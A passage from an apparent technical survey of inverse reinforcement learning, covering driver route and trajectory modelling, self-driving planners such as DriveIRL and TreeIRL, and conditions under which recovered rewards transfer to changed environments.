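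This concern applies to the Google Maps study, which used trips recorded while drivers had navigation switched on. Some of these trips may therefore reflect the app's earlier recommendations as well as drivers' preferences. Kim and colleagues likewise say it is difficult to tell how much navigation services guided the trips in Seoul.

Recording the recommendations would help. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) uses records of which route was recommended on past trips, and whether the driver took it, to estimate the probability that she follows advice. But Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, point out that a trip helps estimate this probability only if the recommended route differs from the one the driver would have taken anyway.

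Even without an app, a detour can have reasons that the data don't show. Tran and colleagues list six explanations for a commuter who appears to avoid a toll road: she may dislike the price, have to reach a school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle, not know about the road, be responding to congestion, or have used the road during a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit her recorded behaviour in all six cases, but only the first is the preference a planner needs to predict the effect of a lower toll.

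A driver's reasons for choosing a route can also vary from trip to trip. The Pittsburgh researchers asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and only six students kept to one route across all six situations. A model that doesn't include the time of day or the weather would have to treat much of this variation as random, although the students may have had a clear reason for each choice.

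## Recovering rewards from driving in traffic

Between junctions, a driver keeps adjusting her speed, her lane and her gap to the car in front. These adjustments depend on how she weighs speed, comfort and risk, which her choice of route reveals only in part. They are also harder to interpret than a route.

A road map has a finite number of segments, but a traffic scene consists of the continuously varying positions and speeds of the driver's car and every car near it. Recording only six of these numbers and rounding each to one of 20 levels already gives 64 million states. A trip across town also has a destination, which explains much of the route before the observer considers any preferences, but five seconds of motorway driving have no such endpoint. Other drivers also react to what the driver does. When the driver moves into a gap, the car behind may brake, so the outcome depends partly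 on someone else's choices.

A driver's immediate goal is often obvious. A car that signals and moves over 300 metres before an exit is almost certainly leaving the motorway. But the exit doesn't explain why the driver drops in behind a lorry rather than speeding up to get in front of it. Suppose going in front makes her 2 metres per second faster but cuts her gap to the next car from two seconds to one. If the observer measures risk as exp(−gap in seconds), the risk rises from 0.14 to 0.37. If she chooses each option half the time and finds them equally comfortable, she must weigh a unit of risk 8.6 times as heavily as a metre per second. Another driver taking the same exit could weigh it 3 or 30 times as heavily.

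### Simulated highways

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used driving as a main example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver tries to keep a safe distance, stay away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintain a reasonable speed and avoid changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these aims. They pointed out that repeating an expert's recorded path would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. In simulation, their feature-matching method learned several driving styles, each from a handful of demonstrations.

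The method's use of a weighted sum of features limits which driving rewards it can represent. A speed of thirty metres per second is comfortable on an empty road but alarming ten metres behind a lorry. In a weighted sum of speed and distance, the last few metres per second change the reward by the same amount in both situations, unless someone thinks to add a feature that combines speed and distance.

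*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) removed this restriction. Its method models the reward with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, here chosen so that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The method estimates the reward at a set of chosen points, often the feature values that the demonstrator visited, and interpolates between them. It also learns how much each feature matters and allows for demonstrators who make mistakes.

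They tested it on two tasks, and it did better than earlier methods on both. The first, Objectworld, is a grid of coloured objects, where a cell's reward depends on how near it is to objects of particular colours. The objects don't move, so a good cell remains good. The second is a simulated highway, where the objects are other vehicles. The same patch of road can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next, so the learner has to value positions relative to moving traffic rather than fixed locations. People also supplied demonstrations for the highway.

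Interpolation works well near the demonstrations. Far from them, a Gaussian process's predictions move towards its prior mean, which doesn't indicate how bad a crash would be.

### Scoring a short list of trajectories

With recorded traffic, solving the Bellman equation for every trial reward is usually out of the question. Many researchers therefore consider only a short list of *candidate trajectories*, each a path and speed for the next few seconds:

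1. Generate candidates from the car's current position and speed.
2. Predict how the surrounding traffic will move, and compute the features of each candidate.
3. Give each candidate a probability of exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the list.
4. Adjust the scoring function to make the human driver's trajectory, or the candidate closest to it, more probable.

This is the maximum entropy method, except that a short sum over candidate trajectories replaces Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. The observer can generate the candidates once, before training, so it never has to plan during training.

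The scorer needs to be accurate in fewer situations than a full reward function because it only compares manoeuvres that a sensible generator would propose. A reward over all states must also assign the right values to driving on the pavement or reversing down a motorway, since an unconstrained planner will exploit a state with a mistakenly high reward. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a related reason for learning only the score. Engineers can write simple rules that generate feasible paths and reject obviously unsafe ones, but they find it hard to specify speed profiles and clearances that feel right.

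An observer can also learn less from the score. Adding the same number to every candidate's score in a scene leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each scene has an undetermined constant, much as each state did in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The observer therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a driver would rather be in dense traffic or on an empty road. Each candidate also ends after a few seconds, so its score has to include the value of the situation the car ends up in. A driver who speeds up to pass a lorry before her exit may therefore appear to enjoy speed for its own sake.

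Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) describe the reward learned in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as tailored to scoring candidate trajectories. They leave open whether it could be used to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

### Merging at a roundabout

In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested the approach on the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic. They used 113 trajectories of cars crossing one roundabout freely, and 233 pairs of cars at another roundabout, where one car merged while the other was already on it. They trained on about two thirds of the recordings.

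The generator finds collision-free paths, smooths them so a car could follow them, and adds a range of speeds. For a merging car, it generates speeds for both yielding and going first. The features are deviation from the speed limit, acceleration in each direction, and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. For merging cars, two more features measure how close the cars are about to come to each other.

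The comparison included three other maximum-entropy methods, which differ in how they approximate the sum over trajectories. One uses only the best trajectory under the current weights. Another approximates the reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function. The third, guided cost learning, trains two neural networks, one for the reward and one for a policy that generates sample trajectories. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and real trajectories, on the training roads and on roads with a different layout.

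| Method | Free driving | Free, new roads | Merging | Merging, new roads | Training minutes (free driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 |
| Quadratic approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 |

The neural method's poor results are weak evidence about neural rewards in general, because 80 or 150 training examples are very few for two networks that start without any features. The sampling method also gave the real trajectories the highest likelihood, but that test favoured it because the researchers computed every method's likelihoods over candidates from their own generator.

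The learned weights are harder to interpret than the predictions. The weight on jerk was 0.363 in free driving and 0.007 in merging, relative to a weight of 1 on forward acceleration. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers care less about jerk when they interact with others. However, they divided each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so the same preference can receive a different weight in a dataset with a different maximum. The two sets of recordings also came from different roundabouts.

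### How the list changes the weights

The choice of candidates can change a weight even when the driver's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a driver brakes gently in 75% of scenes and hard in 25%. The score has one feature, which is 1 for hard braking and 0 for gentle braking. Every list contains one hard-braking candidate, but the number of gentle ones depends on the generator.

| Gentle candidates | Hard candidates | Weight on hard braking |
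|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | +1.10 |

All three weights reproduce the 75% exactly. With nine nearly identical gentle candidates, the model predicts 90% gentle braking for a driver with no preference, so it fits the 75% with a weight that favours hard braking. Route choice is less affected by this problem because the road network determines which routes exist.

Wu and colleagues divide the range of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds about the same number of candidates. This makes the weights depend less on where the generator concentrated its candidates, though they still depend on the features and the bins. In free driving, resampling lowered the average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, it hardly changed the error but raised the likelihood of the real trajectories.

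### One reward for each driver

Huang and colleagues asked whether drivers differ enough to need separate rewards. They chose 100 cars, half of which changed lanes, from the NGSIM dataset's recordings of US Highway 101. For each scene, they generated about 30 five-second candidate trajectories by combining a range of final speeds with staying in the lane or moving left or right. The features covered speed, comfort, the time gaps in front and behind, collisions, and how much the manoeuvre would force other cars to brake.

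For each car, the researchers learned a reward from 35 scenes and tested it on 15 others. They also learned one shared reward from 150 scenes involving 20 cars. The error is the distance between the predicted and real positions after five seconds, using the closest of the three most probable predictions. It averaged 2.07 metres with individual rewards, 23% less than the 2.68 metres with the shared one. Standard rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave 4.99 metres. These two baselines made only one prediction each, so the best-of-three measure put them at a disadvantage.

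The individual rewards had an advantage too. Each car took 50 to 70 seconds to cross the recorded stretch, and the researchers cut its trajectory into 50 five-second pieces. These pieces must overlap heavily, so nearly every test scene shares several seconds with a training scene from the same car. The shared reward had this benefit for at most 20 of the 100 cars. Part of the 23% may therefore reflect what each driver was doing during that minute, such as hurrying past a slow lorry, rather than a lasting preference.

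DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, warn that most ordinary trips don't reveal differences between drivers. Their method therefore pools many recordings of the same driver to infer her traits. They demonstrate it on simulated drivers, making a driver cautious by having her perceive other cars as larger than they are. She keeps a longer gap because she misjudges distances, but an observer could easily attribute the gap to a stronger dislike of risk.

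Huang and colleagues also measured how much the reactions of other drivers matter:

| Version | Error with individual rewards (m) | Error with a shared reward (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Other cars keep to their recorded paths | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| No feature for making others brake | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Same rewards, but simple rules forecast the other cars | 2.32 | 2.72 |

When the other cars couldn't react, the model fitted the training scenes slightly better and the test scenes worse. Some candidates ended in a crash or a near miss in the simulation, even though a real driver could have chosen them because the car behind would have made room. The model then gave too little weight to the driver's rejection of them. The last row is closest to how a self-driving car would use the rewards, since the car can't know in advance what others will do. The advantage of individual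 rewards falls from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres in that row.

### Crashes that nobody demonstrates

Recordings of competent drivers contain almost no crashes, so the penalty for crashing is nearly impossible to learn from them. The gradient for the crash weight is observed crashes minus expected crashes. If some candidate trajectories crash but no demonstration does, the gradient is negative at every training step, and the weight keeps falling until training stops or a penalty on large weights halts it. If no candidate crashes either, the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its initial value.

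Suppose each scene offers a safe candidate and one that crashes, equal in all other respects, and let c be the penalty for a crash. The model gives the safe candidate a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−c)). With c = 10, the predicted crash rate is about one in 22,000 scenes. Raising c to 20 improves the average log-likelihood by less than 0.0001 per scene, so even a large dataset barely separates the two values. They can still lead a planner to different decisions. If a manoeuvre gains one unit of reward and causes a crash with probability p, the planner will take it whenever p is below 1/c, which is 10% for the first value and 5% for the second, both absurdly high for a real road.

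Researchers therefore handle this part of the reward outside the learning process. Huang and colleagues set the collision weight to −10 by hand and report that this gave more accurate predictions than learning it. Wu and colleagues' generator proposes only collision-free paths, so their reward doesn't need a collision penalty. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes a similar pattern across self-driving research, in which learned methods mostly handle higher-level decisions such as manoeuvres, while conventional methods work beneath them as a safety layer.

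### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional built DriveIRL, a planner that used a learned score to control a real car in dense city traffic. They trained the scorer on 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. They left out scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other traffic.

A fixed procedure generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, from hard braking to moderate acceleration, all of which return to the centre of the lane. A safety filter then tests each one against a scenario in which the other vehicles brake hard, and the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly. The filter rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, using features such as time to collision, jerk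 and the speed of the vehicle ahead.

The human's own trajectory is not on the list of candidates, so training needs a substitute. Phan-Minh and colleagues used the candidate closest to it, after removing any that looked unsafe. Without this filter, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. A path can be very close to a safe driver's and still end in a collision, so choosing the substitute by closeness alone trained the network to prefer some dangerous candidates.

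Other variants show how an average can hide such cases. In normal training, the researchers shifted the car's starting position slightly at random so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. Without these shifts, the average distance from the human's path stayed at 2.29 metres, but the tailgating rate rose from 0.015 to 0.055. Removing the jerk feature reduced the average distance to 2.20 metres but nearly doubled the tailgating rate. An observer who judged the rewards only by average distance would therefore have preferred the version without the jerk feature to the original, despite its higher tailgating rate.

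On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, for example at construction zones.

### Tree search, learned scores and imitation

DriveIRL's fixed list has a weakness in emergencies, because most of its candidates brake or accelerate too much for any given scene and the filter may remove all the comfortable ones. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a search. From the current scene, the planner chooses one of five levels of jerk every half second for eight seconds, which allows about 150 billion sequences. *Monte Carlo tree search* explores the promising sequences by simulating their outcomes, and after 400 rounds it outputs 100 candidates.

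| Part of the planner | DriveIRL | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | Fixed procedure | Tree search |
| Avoiding collisions | Optional filter with fixed rules | Hand-set penalties in the search |
| Choosing among candidates | Score learned from people | Score learned from people |

TreeIRL contains two rewards. Its engineers wrote the first, which guides the search, with weights of 10 on collisions and clearance and 0.2 or less on everything else. Only the second, which is used to pick the most human-like candidate, is learned from demonstrations, using 1,360 hours of driving.

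Tomov and colleagues compared several planners in 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas, in 134 especially difficult scenes where another car cut in, and on public roads. One planner, PBP, learned by imitation to predict a path without scoring candidate paths. Tree search on its own used no learned score.

| Planner | Collisions per scene | Distance from human (m) | Collisions per difficult cut-in | Road miles per safety takeover |
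|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP (imitation) | 0.05 | 3.86 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tree search alone | 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.31 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 0.01 | 3.53 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.16 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 0.01 | 3.75 | 0.19 | 17.9 |

PBP, the imitation planner, stayed about as close to the human drivers as the other planners did but had about five times as many collisions. These results don't show that learning a reward prevented collisions, because tree search with hand-set weights was equally safe in ordinary scenes. The safer planners in the table all choose from a restricted set of sensible candidates. PBP was designed to forecast traffic, so an imitation method built for control might have done better.

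The learned score made a clearer difference when Tomov and colleagues added it to tree search in TreeIRL. Collisions in the difficult cut-ins fell from 0.31 to 0.19 per scene. On the road, the distance between uncomfortable moments rose from 1.4 to 2.4 miles, and the distance between takeovers more than doubled. In the difficult scenes, DriveIRL with its filter had slightly fewer collisions than TreeIRL, but its abrupt braking lowered its comfort score to 0.75, compared with 0.87 for TreeIRL.

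Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road. That ratio fits only takeovers caused by failing to slow down for the vehicle ahead, of which DriveIRL had 25 in 64 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268 miles. Across all safety takeovers, the improvement is about 12-fold. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgment, and when the researchers replayed them in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

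With its filter, DriveIRL completed 6.9 miles without a safety takeover in its first test, but it averaged one every 6.8 miles in the longer tests that followed. If takeovers occur at random at that rate, a planner has about a 36% chance of completing 6.9 miles without one.

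## Recovering a reward that holds in a changed environment

An observer who learns a reward on one road network usually wants to use it on another, or on the same network after a bridge has closed. Piot and colleagues used altered decision problems to show that a copied policy can fail when the dynamics change. A recovered reward can also fail if it contains potential shaping, as in the footbridge example from the café grid.

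### A false incentive in three rooms

An agent moves between three rooms, A, B and C, by pressing one of two buttons. "Stay" leaves it where it is. "Go" takes it from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Each step it begins in C earns a reward of 1, whichever button it presses, and steps that begin in the other rooms earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best plan is to go to C and stay there, which gives a total discounted reward of 10 starting from C.

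Suppose the observer's method returns a shaped version of this reward, with a potential of 2 in B and 0 elsewhere.

| Room and button | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 0 | 1.8 |
| B, stay | 0 | −0.2 |
| B, go | 0 | −2 |
| C, stay | 1 | 1 |
| C, go | 1 | 1 |

The extra terms do no harm in the original rooms because they cancel. Going from A to B adds 1.8, and leaving B on the next step subtracts 2, which is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when the agent is still in A.

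Now someone opens a door so that "go" leads from A straight to C. The shaped reward still gives 1.8 for pressing "go" in A, but the agent no longer passes through B, where that amount would have been cancelled. Under the shaped reward, shuttling between C and A is worth (1 + 0.9 × 1.8)/(1 − 0.81) = 13.8, which beats the 10 for staying in C. The observer therefore predicts that the agent will shuttle forever, although doing so is worth only 5.3 under the true reward. Any potential above 1.11 in B leads to the same mistake.

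### The altered maze and the disabled ant

AIRL, the adversarial method that splits its estimate into a reward and a potential, was an early attempt to solve this problem. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested it by learning a reward in one simulated environment and then using that reward to train a new policy in a changed one. In the first task, the agent had to go around a wall on the left in a small maze, and on the right in the altered maze. The second task used a four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. In the changed environment, its two front legs were shrunk and disabled.

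| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41 |
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −59 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 316 |

Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better. With the state-only reward, the maze agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait it had not needed before, but it scored only 41% as high as an ant trained on the true reward.

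The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because GAIL's policy was not trained in the changed environment. The two versions of AIRL give better evidence, because both trained a new policy there and differed only in whether the reward could depend on the action. The action-dependent reward encouraged the agent to repeat its old path through the maze, which the new wall blocked.

### What AIRL's result requires

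The guarantee behind these results requires the true reward to depend only on the state. In the three rooms, this rules out the shaped reward, which differs between the two buttons in A, and every other shaped version except those that only add a constant. The paper also proves a converse, that any reward giving the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

The observer can check the assumption by taking the logarithm of the ratio of "stay" to "go" presses in each of the three rooms. If the reward depends only on the room, each logarithm is proportional to the drop in value from that room to the next, so the three logarithms add up to zero around the circle. If every press of "go" also lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, they add up to 0.6 when λ = 1.

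The dynamics must also satisfy the linking condition, which the 8 by 8 grid met only with a stay action. Cao and colleagues point out that the original condition leaves the role of the agent's choices unclear. If the agent has only one action, chance alone could link every state, but the agent's behaviour would reveal nothing about its reward. Their corrected version requires the agent's actions, not just chance, to separate the linked states.

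A state-only reward is often implausible on a road, so an observer of drivers may need evidence from a second environment.

### Two environments or two discount factors

Suppose the observer watches two soft-optimal agents with the same reward in different environments, or one agent before and after a change. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown state values v₁ and v₂. Since the reward is the same, the formulas must agree for every state and action:

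λ · log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ · log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[v₂(s′)]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to a constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both policies.

Rolland and colleagues gave a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. The coefficients of the unknowns form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, and the two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments they tried, each with 18 states and five actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35. A 100-cell grid also passed the test when the two agents differed only in how often their moves went astray, 20% of the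 time for one and 40% for the other.

For the three rooms, the required rank is 5. Observing the agent before and after someone opens the new door gives a rank of only 4. In both layouts, the agent enters A only by pressing "go" in C and leaves A only by pressing "go" in A, so a potential in A cancels in both. If "go" instead moves the agent the other way around the circle in the second environment, the rank is 5.

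Two agents in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. With the shaped reward, which has a potential of 2 in B, an agent with γ = 0.9 gains nothing overall from the shaping when it enters B. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the 1.8 on entry outweighs the later loss, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Under the shaped reward, this second agent would therefore press "go" in A more often than it really does. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors determine the reward exactly when a single agent's behaviour would determine a state-only reward in that environment. Their result also covers rewards that depend on actions, but the observer has to know both discount factors, which are hard to know if the agents are people.

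### Transfer without full identification

Some ambiguity about the reward, such as how strongly a driver prefers dry days, remains no matter how many environments the observer sees. This ambiguity doesn't change which policy is best as long as the driver still can't affect the weather, because adding any function of the weather to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition. It holds if observing a third agent, in the environment where the observer wants to use the reward, would not narrow the possible rewards further. Every reward that fits the first two agents then leads to an optimal policy in this third environment. The condition is also necessary, and the observer can check it without any data from the third environment by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

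In the three rooms, the agent's behaviour before and after the new door leaves a potential in A undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless if the door becomes slippery, so that "go" in A sometimes leads to B instead of C. But it matters if "go" in C starts leading to B, because the reward for that press still includes the potential for entering A.

They tested the condition on two tasks with variables that no action affects. On a grid with changing wind, they observed agents under different wind patterns. After four agents, further observations added no information, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new pattern, although it still differed from the true reward. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The reward learned from two firms still predicted the behaviour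 of a third whose productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could recover all three weights exactly from the two firms.

### How different the second environment must be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show that the condition can mislead an observer who has only finite data. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions do not affect which state it moves to. In the second, one action slightly raises the chance of staying in the zero-reward state. The two environments satisfy the rank condition however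 small this effect is.

A reward with the opposite sign, which penalises the good state, still fits both agents almost perfectly, because neither has much control over where it goes. In a third environment, where actions matter a great deal, an agent that follows the reversed reward falls about 4.8 short of the best possible total, on a scale where a reward of 1 on every step totals 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how much two environments differ using *principal angles*. Each reward can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The reward changes that behaviour in an environment cannot reveal form a subspace, and the principal angles measure how far the subspaces for two environments tilt away from each other. One angle is always zero, because behaviour never reveals whether a constant has been added to the reward. If the next angle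 is also zero, the rank condition fails. If it is small but not zero, some harmful change is almost undetectable in both environments.

The table compares three possible second environments for the three rooms. The percentages show how often a maximum-entropy agent with λ = 1 stays in A, B and C. In the original rooms, the agent stays 34%, 32% and 80% of the time under both the true and the shaped reward.

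| Second environment | Rank | Next angle | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" runs the other way around | 5 | 3.3° | 32%, 34%, 80% | 28%, 31%, 85% |
| New door from A to C | 4 | 0° | 29%, 29%, 71% | 16%, 20%, 46% |
| The two buttons swap effects | 5 | 84° | 34%, 32%, 80% | 98%, 3%, 45% |

Reversing the circle satisfies the rank condition but barely separates the two rewards. The observer would need about 280 decisions in C before the gap there reached two standard errors. With the new door she would need about 13, although the door leaves other shaped rewards undetected. Swapping the buttons avoids both problems. The shaped reward still gives 1.8 for "go", which now keeps the agent in A, so under that reward the agent would hardly ever leave.

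Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward transfers to any dynamics, within a chosen error, if it fits two agents closely enough and their environments differ enough by this measure. With a single agent, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how quickly an observer could learn a state-only reward if she could design the environments herself, instead of taking whatever second environment she could find. They assumed a strictly optimal agent, which makes the scale of the reward arbitrary, so they set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1.

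Their procedure has two stages:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in the same experiment. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent.

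If the agent is indifferent between a state and a 30% chance of the best one, that state has a reward of 0.3. With 64 states, the observer needs six experiments to find the best state, six for the worst, and about seven more to measure all the others to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But a single wrong answer from the agent could send the search in the wrong direction.

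Few observers can change the environment this freely. For an observer with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule that picks the environment expected to rule out the most rewards if the agent gives its least informative response. They tested the rule on 10 by 10 mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5.

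In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a robot performs a series of tasks for one person. The person's reward in each task has a known part, such as a bonus for parking the car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as consideration for pedestrians. If the robot can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs depends only on the accuracy required, not on the number of states.

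If someone else chooses the tasks, the robot may never learn the reward, but a method from Amin and colleagues still limits its mistakes. The robot keeps a region of rewards that remain possible and plans with the reward at the region's centre. When its plan is clearly worse than the person's, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out about half the region. The robot then draws a new region around what is left. With d unknown reward values and a tolerated loss of ε, it makes at most on the order of d² · log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. If the task never changes, one demonstration is enough, because the robot can copy it.

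### Choosing the most informative dynamics

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who has a fixed list of environments and wants to use as few demonstrations as possible. This is a realistic problem in robotics, where changing the friction or weight of an object is often cheaper than paying a skilled operator. Their method assumes a soft-optimal agent with a known λ and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features:

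1. Collect demonstrations from each environment in turn, until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. For each environment, use the estimate to compute how strongly the agent's behaviour there would respond to a change in each direction of the weights.
3. Pick the environment that would reveal the most about the directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
4. Collect new demonstrations there, update the estimate and return to step 2.

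The guarantee bounds the worst loss, across the listed environments, of an agent that plans with the recovered reward. Let n be the number of rounds, m the number of demonstrations per round and d the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal. For deterministic dynamics, this loss is at most about λ · d²/(n · m), ignoring constants and logarithms, if the first step takes no more than half the rounds and m is not too large. A longer list of environments makes the first step longer but doesn't otherwise slow learning. In an environment outside the list, the agent may have an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from directions that no listed environment reveals.

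Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, each with three possible goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start, without step 1, did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up after about 60. The actively chosen mazes were often ones where the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the agent wandered evenly through the open cells, which showed that no open cell was worth more than another.

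Another test used ten random 20-state environments, collected 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one version, the ten environments differed from each other by similar amounts, and in the other, some were much more alike than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
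| Active choice after step 1 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

In the first version, using several environments mattered far more than how the observer chose them. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, so estimating a reward does not always improve transfer. The version that skipped step 1 did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. All the agents were simulated and behaved exactly as the method assumes.

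### From the theory to a test

An observer who wants a reward that transfers can proceed as follows:

1. List the changes she wants to predict. If the agent will gain control over something it could not influence before, past behaviour can't show how much it values that.
2. Restrict the reward to states or to a few features if that is plausible, and check whether one environment is then enough.
3. If it isn't, run the rank test on each candidate for a second environment. If none passes, check the weaker condition for the environment where she will use the reward.
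4. Among the candidates that pass, prefer those with a large angle. When she has only estimates of the dynamics, the matrix's second-smallest singular value should exceed ε · √(2k) · γ, where ε is the largest error in any transition matrix, k the number of actions and γ the larger discount factor. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.025.
5. Collect a first batch of demonstrations, then choose further environments where the rewards that still fit predict different behaviour.
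6. Set one environment aside for testing.

Rolland and colleagues note that a single agent can provide behaviour in both environments if its surroundings change, its reward stays the same and it adapts to the change. For route choice, a closed bridge or a new toll could be such a change, once drivers have adapted to it.

To test transfer, the observer fixes the reward, λ and γ before looking at the held-out behaviour. She then computes the choice probabilities that the reward implies in the new environment and scores them by the likelihood they assign to the agent's actual choices. Two useful baselines are a policy cloned from the old environment and planning with the log-policy reward, since both fit the old behaviour without separating the agent's aims from the old dynamics. If the recovered reward doesn't score higher than these baselines, the test has shown no advantage in transfer.

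The held-out environment must also be one where a wrong reward would lead to wrong predictions. If the observer of the three rooms held out the reversed circle and recorded 100 decisions in each room, the shaped reward would usually pass the test. If the observer instead held out the environment with the buttons swapped, a handful of decisions in room A would show that the reward was wrong.

If the inferred reward fails in a changed environment, the observer can fit one reward to the behaviour from all the environments together. A good fit suggests that the first estimate contained shaping. If no single reward fits, either the agent's reward differs between environments or the observer is wrong about the dynamics or about how the agent chooses its actions.

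## Checking the assumptions about how the agent behaves

A reward can fit the behaviour from every environment the observer has tried and still be wrong, because the fit depends on a model of how the agent behaves. Most methods assume that the agent knows the dynamics, discounts the future at a fixed rate, wants the same thing throughout and sees nothing that the observer doesn't. If one of these assumptions is false, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

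### A short cut that the agent believes is blocked

A man walks from home to the station every morning. The path through the park takes 3 minutes and the canal path takes 7. He takes the canal path because he believes the park's far gate is locked, although the city reopened it last year. After 3 minutes the canal path reaches a junction, with the station 4 minutes straight ahead and a pub 2 minutes to the side.

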